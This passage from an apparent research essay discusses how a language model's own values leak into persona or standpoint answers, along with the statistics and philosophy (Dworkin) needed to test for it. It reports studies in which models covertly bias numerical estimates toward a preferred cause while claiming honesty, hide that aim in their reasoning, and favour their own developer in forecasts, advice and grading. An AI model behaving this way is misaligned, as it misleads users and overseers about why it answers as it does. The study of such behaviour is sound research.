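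How strongly models cluster by family depends on the measure. Costa and colleagues measured *moral robustness*, how consistently a model repeats its ratings when it plays the same persona. Family explained about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). A rating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically varied by about 0.01 points between repeats, compared with 0.3 for Grok 4. They also measured *moral susceptibility*, how much the average ratings differ between personas. Family explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.137).

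Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training and susceptibility mainly from the earlier training on text that all the models have in common. The evidence about susceptibility is weak because, with six families and 15 models, chance alone would produce a figure of about 36%. A real family effect could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

The regression may work better for values whose defaults vary within model families, because the researcher can then give each family its own constant and compare only models from the same developer. Zhang and colleagues found no clear separation between developers on business effectiveness, though some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) measured the environmental attitudes of 31 models and found no systematic relationship with the models'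 size or country of origin. It would also be sensible to repeat the regression with one family left out at a time, to check that the slope does not depend on any single family.

### Defaults and movement under a persona

Several studies measure how far a persona moves a model from its default. It is tempting to look for leakage by asking whether the default predicts this movement, but the result is easy to misread. Movement is S − D, so the regression becomes

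S − D = a + (b − 1) × D

Without leakage, b is 0 and the slope for movement is −1, because all the models end up at the position that the persona requires and those that started further away have moved further. With complete leakage, the slope for movement is 0. Faithful models would therefore show a strong relationship between default and movement.

Kunkel and colleagues define persona sensitivity as the average distance between a model's default position and its positions under six professional roles, such as a chief financial officer. By default, 19 of the 31 models gave greener answers than the average German about both feelings and thoughts on the environment. Such a model has to shift further to play an opponent of environmental policy than to play a campaigner, so its sensitivity score partly reflects its default position. Another of their measures is more useful for detecting leakage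 because it compares a model's answers with the surveyed attitudes of five groups of Germans, a target that doesn't depend on the model.

Costa and colleagues do not report whether a model's default predicts its susceptibility. Their published averages give a correlation of about −0.23 between a model's overall rating with no persona and its susceptibility, which is too weak to mean much with 15 models. Susceptibility can also miss leakage entirely. If a model's own concern for loyalty added half a point to every persona's rating, the personas would still differ from one another by the same amount. Regressing each persona's ratings on the model's default would detect this. Costa and colleagues have released the ratings for every model, persona and question, so anyone could run that regression.

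Debevc and colleagues asked more directly whether a left-libertarian default makes the opposite persona harder to play. If it did, the authoritarian-right persona should have been the hardest, but the clearest failure was the authoritarian-left persona. It gave left-wing answers to 74% of economic questions but authoritarian answers to only 48% of social ones. These averages exclude the smallest Gemma model, which scored at chance throughout. The authoritarian-right persona gave authoritarian answers to about 67% of the same social questions.

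If a libertarian default had leaked equally into every persona, it would have made both authoritarian personas less authoritarian. The models were evidently able to give authoritarian answers, but they did so less when the persona was also left-wing. A search for refusal phrases found them in only about 0.04% of the explanations, so refusals don't account for the difference.

The explanations suggest that interpretation affects the scores. One Gemma model, playing the authoritarian left, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. Another answer rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The test counts both replies as libertarian, but an authoritarian socialist could reasonably give either. The models' own views may also have made these readings more likely. Debevc and colleagues could not separate the effects of training data, safety training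 and the questionnaire's scoring.

The economic answers fit mild leakage somewhat better. Models playing the two left-wing personas gave answers on the requested side 70% and 74% of the time, compared with 68% and 62% for the two right-wing personas. But some personas may be harder to play, and all of the models leaned the same way, so there was no right-wing model for comparison.

### The Donation Bet

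*Value Leakage*, by Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, is the most extensive comparison of models that uses the term "leakage". It defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer "contrary to the user's explicit or implied preferences". The definition covers more than moral standpoints. In the paper's tests, the user usually wants accurate or impartial information, and the model's values should make no difference.

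In the Donation Bet, the model estimates an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet depends on the answer. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user and a friend will donate to a good cause, and otherwise they will donate to a bad one. In a second version, an estimate below the threshold helps the good cause. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt does not mention a bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side about half the time. The bias is

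bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions. If 90% of estimates land there, the bias is 0.8. If 58% do, it is 0.16.

Across nine questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16. Qwen3.6 was much less biased than the earlier Qwen3.5. The bias persisted when the good cause was UNICEF and when the prompt omitted the bad cause. It was at or near its strongest when an estimate on the wrong side meant only that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked, so the values behind it go beyond support for charity.

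Betley and colleagues call leakage covert if a user who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased. In one example, only an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its figure to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while stating that it was giving an honest figure.

A single estimate can't show whether the model was biased, because the estimate might have fallen on the good side without any bias. The researchers therefore estimated the total share of biased replies from the distribution of answers. They then assumed that the replies with the most candid reasoning were the biased ones, which gives a minimum for how much bias the models concealed. Even under this assumption, a large part of the bias in Claude models had to come from replies that denied any influence. Qwen3.6 and Gemini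 3.1 Pro often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side, but mostly left this out of the final answers that users see.

For closed models, the researchers usually had only summaries of the reasoning. When they examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, they found acknowledgments of the influence less often than in the summaries.

### Favouring the model's own company

A bet involving a charity is artificial, and most models recognised it as an attempt at manipulation. Four other tests used more realistic requests and varied only the names of companies or their models.

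| Test | What the user asks for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Bubble | The chance that the AI bubble bursts within five years, with a mention of a possible investment | Claude models gave lower chances when the investment was in Anthropic |
| AGI Tweet | The chance that any company reaches human-level AI through language models, after a sceptical tweet that tags a company | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher chances when the tweet tagged Anthropic |
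| Job Offer | Research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one | Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic |
| Agentic Grading | The best of four answers, each labelled with a model's name | Claude Code preferred answers labelled as an Anthropic model's, and OpenAI's Codex preferred its own company's on one of two datasets |

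OpenAI's models showed no such bias in the first three tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In the AI Bubble test, a model might take the question to be about the named company's prospects, which would partly justify the result. The tweet test can't be read that way, because the user asks about any company.

The Job Offer test shows how values can influence an answer without any false statement. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on "job crafting", the idea that employees can make a dull role more interesting, in 50% of replies when the offer was from Anthropic and 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of leaving in the first case. A utilitarian adviser could be similarly selective about consequences, mentioning only those that favour honesty. Scoring only the final verdict might miss this selectivity.

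Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in the summarised reasoning for 58% of its replies about Anthropic's offers, but most models hardly ever did. In the grading test, instructing the agent to load only the information needed for a fair assessment removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. Telling the agents exactly which columns to load removed the bias in both.

Another test measured the models' preferences separately from the answers those preferences might bias. The models rated 100 leisure activities and later, in new conversations, were asked to choose at random between pairs of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated strongly with how often it picked each activity (r = 0.82). When it had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. This analysis resembles the regression described earlier but compares activities within one model. The researchers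 could not rule out that the ratings partly reflected what the model thought best for the friends.

### Different values or different tendencies to leak

Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse. They also note that a lower score may mean that a model's values leak less or that its values are weaker. GPT-5.6 might have as strong a preference about the donation as Claude does and keep it out of its estimates, or it might have almost no preference about where the money goes.

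Shifting the values within each model would separate these explanations. For simplicity, suppose that bias equals the strength of a value multiplied by the model's tendency to leak. In the invented figures below, model A has a bias of 0.80 and model B has a bias of 0.16, and there are two possible explanations for model B's bias.

| | Strength of value | Tendency to leak | Bias | Bias after lowering the strength by 1 |
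|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model B, if its values are weaker | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Model B, if it leaks less | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

If model B has weaker values, lowering them by one unit reduces its bias by 0.10, the same as for model A. If model B instead leaks less, its bias falls by only 0.02. Lowering the value works better than raising it here, because bias can't exceed 1 and model A's is already close to 1.

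The researcher would need a separate measure of the value's strength, such as how often a model chooses to send money to the good cause when no estimate is involved. Dividing the change in bias by the change in this measure gives each model's tendency to leak, even if training shifted the two models' values by different amounts. A placebo copy is still necessary because training that made a model's estimates more erratic would also push its bias towards zero, which would look like a reduction in the value.

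Outside researchers could try this on open models such as Qwen3.6, but for most closed models they would need the developer's help. The same experiment would help explain why two models give different utilitarian answers. If one model recommends telling the widow the truth more often than another, it may value honesty more or be worse at setting its own values aside, and comparing unmodified models can't show which.

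## Reading the results: leakage, interpretive choice or side effect

Suppose a researcher has completed a fine-tuning test. All figures here are invented. The target value is autonomy, meaning respect for people's choices even when they choose badly. Each score is the share of answers that favour autonomy. The researcher instructs the model to answer as an act utilitarian who considers foreseeable consequences and total welfare, but doesn't define welfare.

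Three philosophers have marked 60 questions as settled and 60 as open. In the settled questions, the theory rules out the autonomy answer on either account of welfare, so a model that applied the theory perfectly would score 0. In one of these, a patient with a dangerous infection wants to leave an isolation ward and would probably infect dozens of people. In the open questions, the two accounts give different answers. For example, an old climber wants to climb one last mountain. He would be happier at home, but the climb matters more to him than happiness does. His daughter could hide his passport without his ever suspecting her, and nobody else would be affected. She should hide it on the pleasure account but not on the preference account.

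The researcher trains one copy of the model to value autonomy more and a placebo copy on the original model's own answers. Both pass the comprehension check, and neither changes its answers to the questions where values are irrelevant.

| Answers | Original | Autonomy copy | Placebo copy | Net change | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standpoint | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.29 | |
| Act utilitarian, settled | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
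| Act utilitarian, open | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The net change is the autonomy copy's score minus the placebo's, and each ratio divides a net change by 0.29. (For simplicity, the default scores are the same for both sets of questions. In a real test, each ratio should use the default answers to its own 60 questions.)

If the net change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin for an average over 60 questions is 1.96 × 0.25 ÷ √60, or about 0.06. The open change of 0.12 is clearly above zero, but the settled change of 0.01 is not. The difference between them is less certain. It is 0.11 with a margin of about 0.09, so the true difference could be as small as 0.02.

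The settled scores are also near the bottom of the scale, where the same change in odds moves a score less. Doubling the odds of an autonomy answer raises a score of 0.50 to 0.67, but a score of 0.10 only to 0.18. Recalculating the ratios from the log odds of the average scores gives about 0.08 and 0.40, so the contrast remains.

### An interval for the ratio

The ratio of 0.41 needs its own margin of error. Dividing the limits for the open change by 0.29 gives an approximate range of 0.20 to 0.63. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls this the zero-variance method, because it treats the denominator as exact when it is also an estimate. The error is small here, but if the true ratio were 1, and the two changes were equally variable and uncorrelated, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true ratio only about 83% of the time.

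A bootstrap accounts for the noise in both changes. The researcher draws 60 questions at random, with replacement, from the 60 open ones, keeping each question's default change and utilitarian change paired. The researcher then divides the average utilitarian change by the average default change to get a ratio. The interval is the middle 95% of the ratios from 2,000 such draws.

Keeping the pairs together matters because the two changes may be correlated. If they are equally variable and uncorrelated, the interval should run from roughly 0.19 to 0.68. With a correlation of 0.5, it narrows to about 0.21 to 0.60. The settled ratio of 0.03 has an interval of about −0.19 to 0.26 when the changes are uncorrelated, so this test can't rule out a fair amount of leakage on settled questions. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many questions.

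Franz recommends the ordinary bootstrap only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. In the example it is about a ninth. With the same 60 questions and the same spread, a shift that moved the default answers by less than about 0.10 would fail this condition. Fieller's method, an older formula, still works for weak shifts. If the net changes were 0.05 by default and 0.02 under the standpoint, the ratio would still be 0.4, but the method's 95% interval would include every possible number. Franz argues that this interval correctly reflects the data, because the ratio has no limit if the denominator could be zero. Researchers shouldn't report only the ratios with finite intervals, because those intervals may then contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time.

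Averaging a separate ratio for each question would be worse, because some denominators will be close to zero. In Franz's simulations, larger samples could make this method's intervals less accurate.

These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, so a researcher who has trained several autonomy copies should report a ratio for each.

### What each pattern supports

The example shows one of several possible patterns. The table applies if the shift passed its manipulation check and the researcher has subtracted the placebo's effect.

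| Result | What it supports | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Settled answers move towards the target value | Leakage, if the other checks are clean | A shift in the opposite direction, and a test of obedience on a neutral subject |
| Only open answers move | An influence of the default values on how the model fills gaps in the standpoint | Longer instructions that fill the gap each way |
| Value-irrelevant answers move | A side effect, which may explain other movement too | A shift built from better-matched examples |
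| The comprehension check fails | No conclusion about leakage | A weaker shift |
| Only the default answers move | Little or no leakage, if the interval is narrow | The instruction to answer from the model's own view, then more questions |

Several of these results can occur together, so it makes sense to check comprehension first and the value-irrelevant questions next. A slight shift in the answers to irrelevant questions doesn't invalidate the test. If those answers shifted by 0.02 and the settled answers by 0.15, the side effect would probably explain only a small part of the result.

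When settled answers change, the researcher should also look at individual questions. An average change of 0.10 could come from a small change on all 60 questions, or from six questions on which every reply switched. The second pattern suggests that the philosophers missed a reading of the theory that permits the autonomy answer on those six questions.

In the example only the open answers moved, so the next step is to specify the account of welfare. This turns each open question into two settled ones. Suppose that, on the open questions, both trained copies favour autonomy 10% of the time when welfare means pleasure and 80% of the time when it means satisfied preferences. If the replies to the original instruction are a mixture of these two readings, with a share *r* using the preference account, then

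open score = 0.10 + 0.70 × r

The placebo's score of 0.48 implies that *r* is 54%, and the autonomy copy's score of 0.60 implies 71%. A change in how often the model adopts the preference account would therefore explain the whole net change of 0.12.

If the autonomy copy instead scored 0.12 higher than the placebo under each specified version, its values would be affecting something other than the choice of reading, such as its guess at how miserable the climber would be at home. The philosophers' marks don't allow for such differences, so this would count as leakage on settled questions.

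### Three views of the open questions

If the model's own values influence which interpretation it chooses, more data won't show whether that is a fault. Both answers about the climber are consistent with the theory, so the autonomy copy did not misapply it by giving one of them more often. Whether the influence is a fault depends on what the user was entitled to expect from an instruction that left welfare undefined.

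On the strict view, any dependence on the model's values is leakage. The user asked about utilitarianism, and the model's regard for autonomy isn't part of that theory. That regard comes largely from the developer's training choices, so the user gets some of the developer's outlook presented as utilitarianism. The problem is worse when a model is popular, because it may push all its users in the same direction, whereas a thousand philosophy tutors would fill in what the theory leaves open in different ways.

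The problem with the strict view is that the model still needs some way to decide how to read the theory. It could use the account most utilitarians hold, or say that the theory allows either answer. Both are feasible, but the first would need evidence about what utilitarians hold, and the second might not help a user who wanted advice about the passport.

On a permissive view, any answer the standpoint allows is acceptable, and users who care which account of welfare the model uses can specify one. The origin of an answer also doesn't determine whether it is right, just as a mathematician's hope for a result doesn't make the proof less valid.

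This defends each answer separately but doesn't show that the answers are consistent. Suppose a man enjoys a private hobby that his whole village wants him to give up, although it makes none of them less happy. The pleasure account implies that he should carry on, while the preference account implies that he should stop if the villagers' preferences count and are strong enough. A model that used the preference account for the climber and the pleasure account for the hobbyist would favour autonomy both times. Each answer is permitted, but neither account supports both. An examiner who saw only one answer at a time would miss the inconsistency, so a researcher should check which account the model uses across many open questions.

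The remaining view is that the model may use its own values to choose an interpretation if it discloses the choice. In the climber case, it could say that it has taken welfare to mean getting what one prefers, and that if welfare meant pleasure, the daughter should hide the passport. This takes two sentences and lets the user choose. Disclosing every such choice would be tedious, but the model would need to mention only those that affect the answer.

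A model may accurately report that it used the preference account and still be wrong about why it chose that reading. In the Donation Bet, models denied an influence that was evident in their estimates. The reported reading can be compared with the philosophers' marks, but testing a model's claim that its regard for autonomy played no part requires an experiment. A disclosure rule should therefore require the model to state which reading it used and what answer the other reading would give.

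### Dworkin's case for the interpreter's convictions

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that an interpreter's own convictions belong in interpretation. Judges sometimes have to decide cases that statutes and earlier decisions don't clearly settle, and this resembles answering an open question from a requested standpoint. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin says that interpreting a practice means giving it a purpose that makes it "the best possible example of the form or genre" to which it belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* covers this definition and the main replies to it.

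Dworkin (1982), in *Natural Law Revisited*, had already explained the idea by imagining a novel that several authors write in turn. Each has to continue the story so that it becomes the best novel it can be. Suppose one of them receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and has to decide whether Scrooge was born wicked or was made so by the false values of capitalist society. If the text rules out one reading, the author must use the other. If the text fits both equally well, the author should pick the one that makes the better book, and that choice will probably depend on what the author believes about real people like Scrooge.

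Judges do something similar, according to Dworkin. An interpretation of past cases has to fit them well enough, and if more than one does, the judge chooses the one that is better by his own political ideals. Dworkin's example is whether relatives who watch a careless driver injure someone can claim for their emotional damage. The earlier cases might fit both a rule that only people at physical risk can claim and a rule that anyone whose distress was foreseeable can claim. A judge may then prefer the second rule because he thinks it fairer. But if courts have always decided for the manufacturers of faulty products, a judge who believes in consumers' rights can't interpret those decisions as supporting such rights.

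If this account applies to moral theories, the settled questions test whether a model's interpretation fits the theory, and the model's own values may properly influence its answers to the open ones. The model in the example would then be interpreting the theory as it should. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Law's Empire*, a judge's strictness about fit is separate from the judge's politics, so a political liberal may be strict about precedent and a conservative may overturn it. Models could likewise differ in both strictness and values. If a model's answers to settled questions shifted, that would suggest it is lax about fit, while the direction of any shift on open questions would depend on what it values.

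The review also answers the charge that judges just read their own preferences into the law. A judge relies on his moral convictions because he has to think about moral questions, just as a juror has to rely on his beliefs about the world when weighing evidence. This argument doesn't assume that the judge's convictions are correct.

Dworkin doesn't endorse the permissive view. He says a judge's approach must seem right to the judge as a matter of political principle, and not appeal merely because the judge likes the result in the case at hand. A model that switched between accounts of welfare to favour autonomy would fail this requirement. Dworkin admits that the requirement leaves much room for self-deception, but he thinks judges can usually tell when they have met it and when another judge has not.

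He also allows that some questions have no best answer. He thinks it makes no difference to the value of *Hamlet* whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins, so neither reading is correct. "The standpoint allows either" might be the right answer to some open questions for a similar reason, but one would have to argue that neither reading makes the theory better, not just that both fit.

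### Objections to Dworkin's account

Someone who asks what a utilitarian would say may not want the best version of utilitarianism. A student preparing for an exam needs to know what utilitarians hold, including the unattractive parts. A hospital committee using the theory to think through a policy might reasonably prefer the version a careful reader would find most convincing. Dworkin's account gives much stronger support for using the model's values to answer the committee than to answer the student.

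Dworkin's account of interpretation may not be sound outside the law. The *London Review of Books* reviewer, who otherwise admires his book, finds his general claims about interpretation much less credible than his claims about law, and particularly regrets the chain novel analogy. Applying the account to utilitarianism depends on those general claims, because a moral theory has no courts or official precedents.

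Levenbook argues in *The Sustained Dworkin* that Dworkin can't explain which practices a judge should start from. Judges have to know which decisions and rules count as law before they can look for the interpretation that fits them best. But on Dworkin's theory, deciding what counts as law already requires interpretation, so his theory is circular. Dworkin relies on lawyers' broad agreement about the starting points, and Levenbook replies that agreement alone doesn't make them law.

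Her objection has some force against a one-word instruction such as "utilitarian", because somebody has to decide which claims the word covers before asking what fits with them. It has less force against the longer instructions that a leakage test uses, because the researcher writes down the starting points and nobody has to show that they are the true content of utilitarianism.

Levenbook also objects to treating awkward parts of a work as mistakes. She says that cutting lines from a play because it would be better without them improves the play but doesn't interpret it. A model could similarly answer Transplant as if utilitarianism never allowed surgeons to kill a patient for his organs, on the grounds that this makes the theory more attractive. Under the standpoint as specified, that answer would change the theory.

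The literary theorist Stanley Fish makes a more general objection. He argues that any rule meant to constrain interpretation itself needs interpreting, so the text can't constrain how it is read. In his view, lawyers' shared professional training limits their readings. If he is right, the philosophers' training, not the wording of the standpoint, determines which questions in a leakage test count as settled and which as open. That seems tolerable, because the test needs marks on which competent people agree, whatever produces the agreement. But philosophers from a single department might agree for reasons specific to that department, so it would be better to recruit them from several.

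Other critics accept that some interpretations are better than others but deny that there is always a single best one. The legal philosopher John Finnis argues that judges have no common scale for weighing the criteria of a good interpretation against one another, so they should look for good answers without expecting a single correct one. Joseph Raz holds that several incompatible interpretations of the same thing can all be good. Both arguments give some support to the permissive view and make it harder to say that a model should have chosen the other account of welfare. They also strengthen the case for disclosure, since a user who hears only one of two good answers may think it is the only good one.

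In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin says that another judge could start from the same general conception of law and reach a different result by following his own convictions. A single interpreter's judgment carries less risk in court, where other judges can hear an appeal and publish their reasons for disagreeing, than it does for a user who consults one model and usually gets no second opinion.

For open questions, the best general rule seems to be that the model should say which reading it used. The strict view is a better fit when the user wants a description of other people's opinions, as in a simulated survey, because the model's own values are irrelevant to what those people think. The permissive view is hard to accept unless the model is at least required to use one account consistently.

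### Stable readings and changed readings

Whichever view one takes, a leakage test measures only whether the answer depends on the default values within the range of the shift. A reading that stays the same across that range could still have come from the default values.

The leakage ratio may be 0 because the shift was too small to affect the model's choice. Suppose a model's default autonomy weight is 6, and it adopts the preference account whenever that weight is above 3. Raising the weight to 8 or lowering it to 4 leaves the reading the same, so the leakage ratio is 0, but lowering it to 2 would change the reading. A researcher should therefore shift a value in both directions and as far as the checks allow.

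The model may also have kept its reading of utilitarianism after the values that produced it changed. An economist who adopted the preference account as a student because she disliked paternalism might still teach it from habit 30 years later, even if she had since come to accept paternalism. Similarly, a model could have learned its respect for autonomy and its reading of utilitarianism together, and fine-tuning could then have changed only its respect for autonomy. The leakage test can't show whether the two appeared at the same time, but developers who keep copies from earlier in training could check.

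A reading that changes with the model's values may still be well reasoned. The autonomy copy might produce the argument that people care about more than how they feel, and that an account of welfare as pleasure can't explain why the climber should go. Preference utilitarians could make the same argument. The change in the copy's values may have made it more likely to produce or accept the argument, but this doesn't make the argument worse. Dworkin's judges reach different readings because they start from different political convictions, and a critic would still have to show what is wrong with their reasons.

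Philosophers could grade the quality of the reasoning separately from the verdicts, without knowing whether the autonomy or placebo copy wrote each reply. If replies that use the preference account are equally well argued from both copies, the shift changed how often the model chose a good reading. If the autonomy copy's replies more often treat free choice as valuable in itself, the copy is misapplying the theory, even where the theory permits its verdict. That would be evidence of leakage in the reasoning, which scoring only the verdicts would miss.

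### Agreement between the three methods

The example used only fine-tuning. Repeating the test with steering and with a comparison between models would help, because the methods tend to produce different errors. Han and colleagues found that a model's own and prompted values partly share the same directions, so a steering vector can change the utilitarian answers directly. Training can change how a model responds to prompts, as Liu and colleagues found with one-sided data. In a comparison between models, differences in ability or in developers' habits can be mistaken for differences in values.

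Suppose the three methods gave these invented leakage ratios (for the comparison between models, the figure is the regression slope).

| Method | Settled questions | Open questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Model comparison | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The ratios look inconsistent, but the differences between the open and settled figures are much closer to each other. A vector that added autonomy to every answer would raise both steering ratios, and differences in ability between the models could raise both slopes. Subtracting the settled figure from the open one removes either error if it affects both sets of questions equally. It may not, so the comparison is worth repeating in log odds.

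Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose each method detects a real influence of the default values 80% of the time and reports a false one 30% of the time. A single positive result then multiplies the odds of a real influence by 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. If the errors are independent, three positive results multiply the odds by about 19, which raises a 50% probability to 95%. If steering and fine-tuning always give the same result as each other, right or wrong, they count as one method. Three positive results then multiply the odds by only about 7, which raises a 50% probability to 88%.

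Some dependence of this kind is likely, because steering and fine-tuning can both weaken a model's response to instructions. Any mistake in the questions will also affect all three methods, for example if the philosophers marked a question as open when the standpoint settles it. Agreement would be more convincing if at least one method used a fresh set of questions, marked by different philosophers, instead of the same 120.

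When the methods disagree, the pattern can show which flaw is responsible. If steering moves the settled answers and fine-tuning doesn't, the most likely explanation is a shared direction, which the check with two opposed standpoints won't rule out. If only the fine-tuned copies' answers move, the researcher should test whether those copies have become less responsive to prompts. If the models' settled answers differ in line with their defaults, but neither steering nor fine-tuning changes those settled answers, the models may differ in ability or in how developers taught them the theory. This last pattern would be weak evidence of leakage even with a steep slope, provided that steering and fine-tuning had both clearly changed the default answers.
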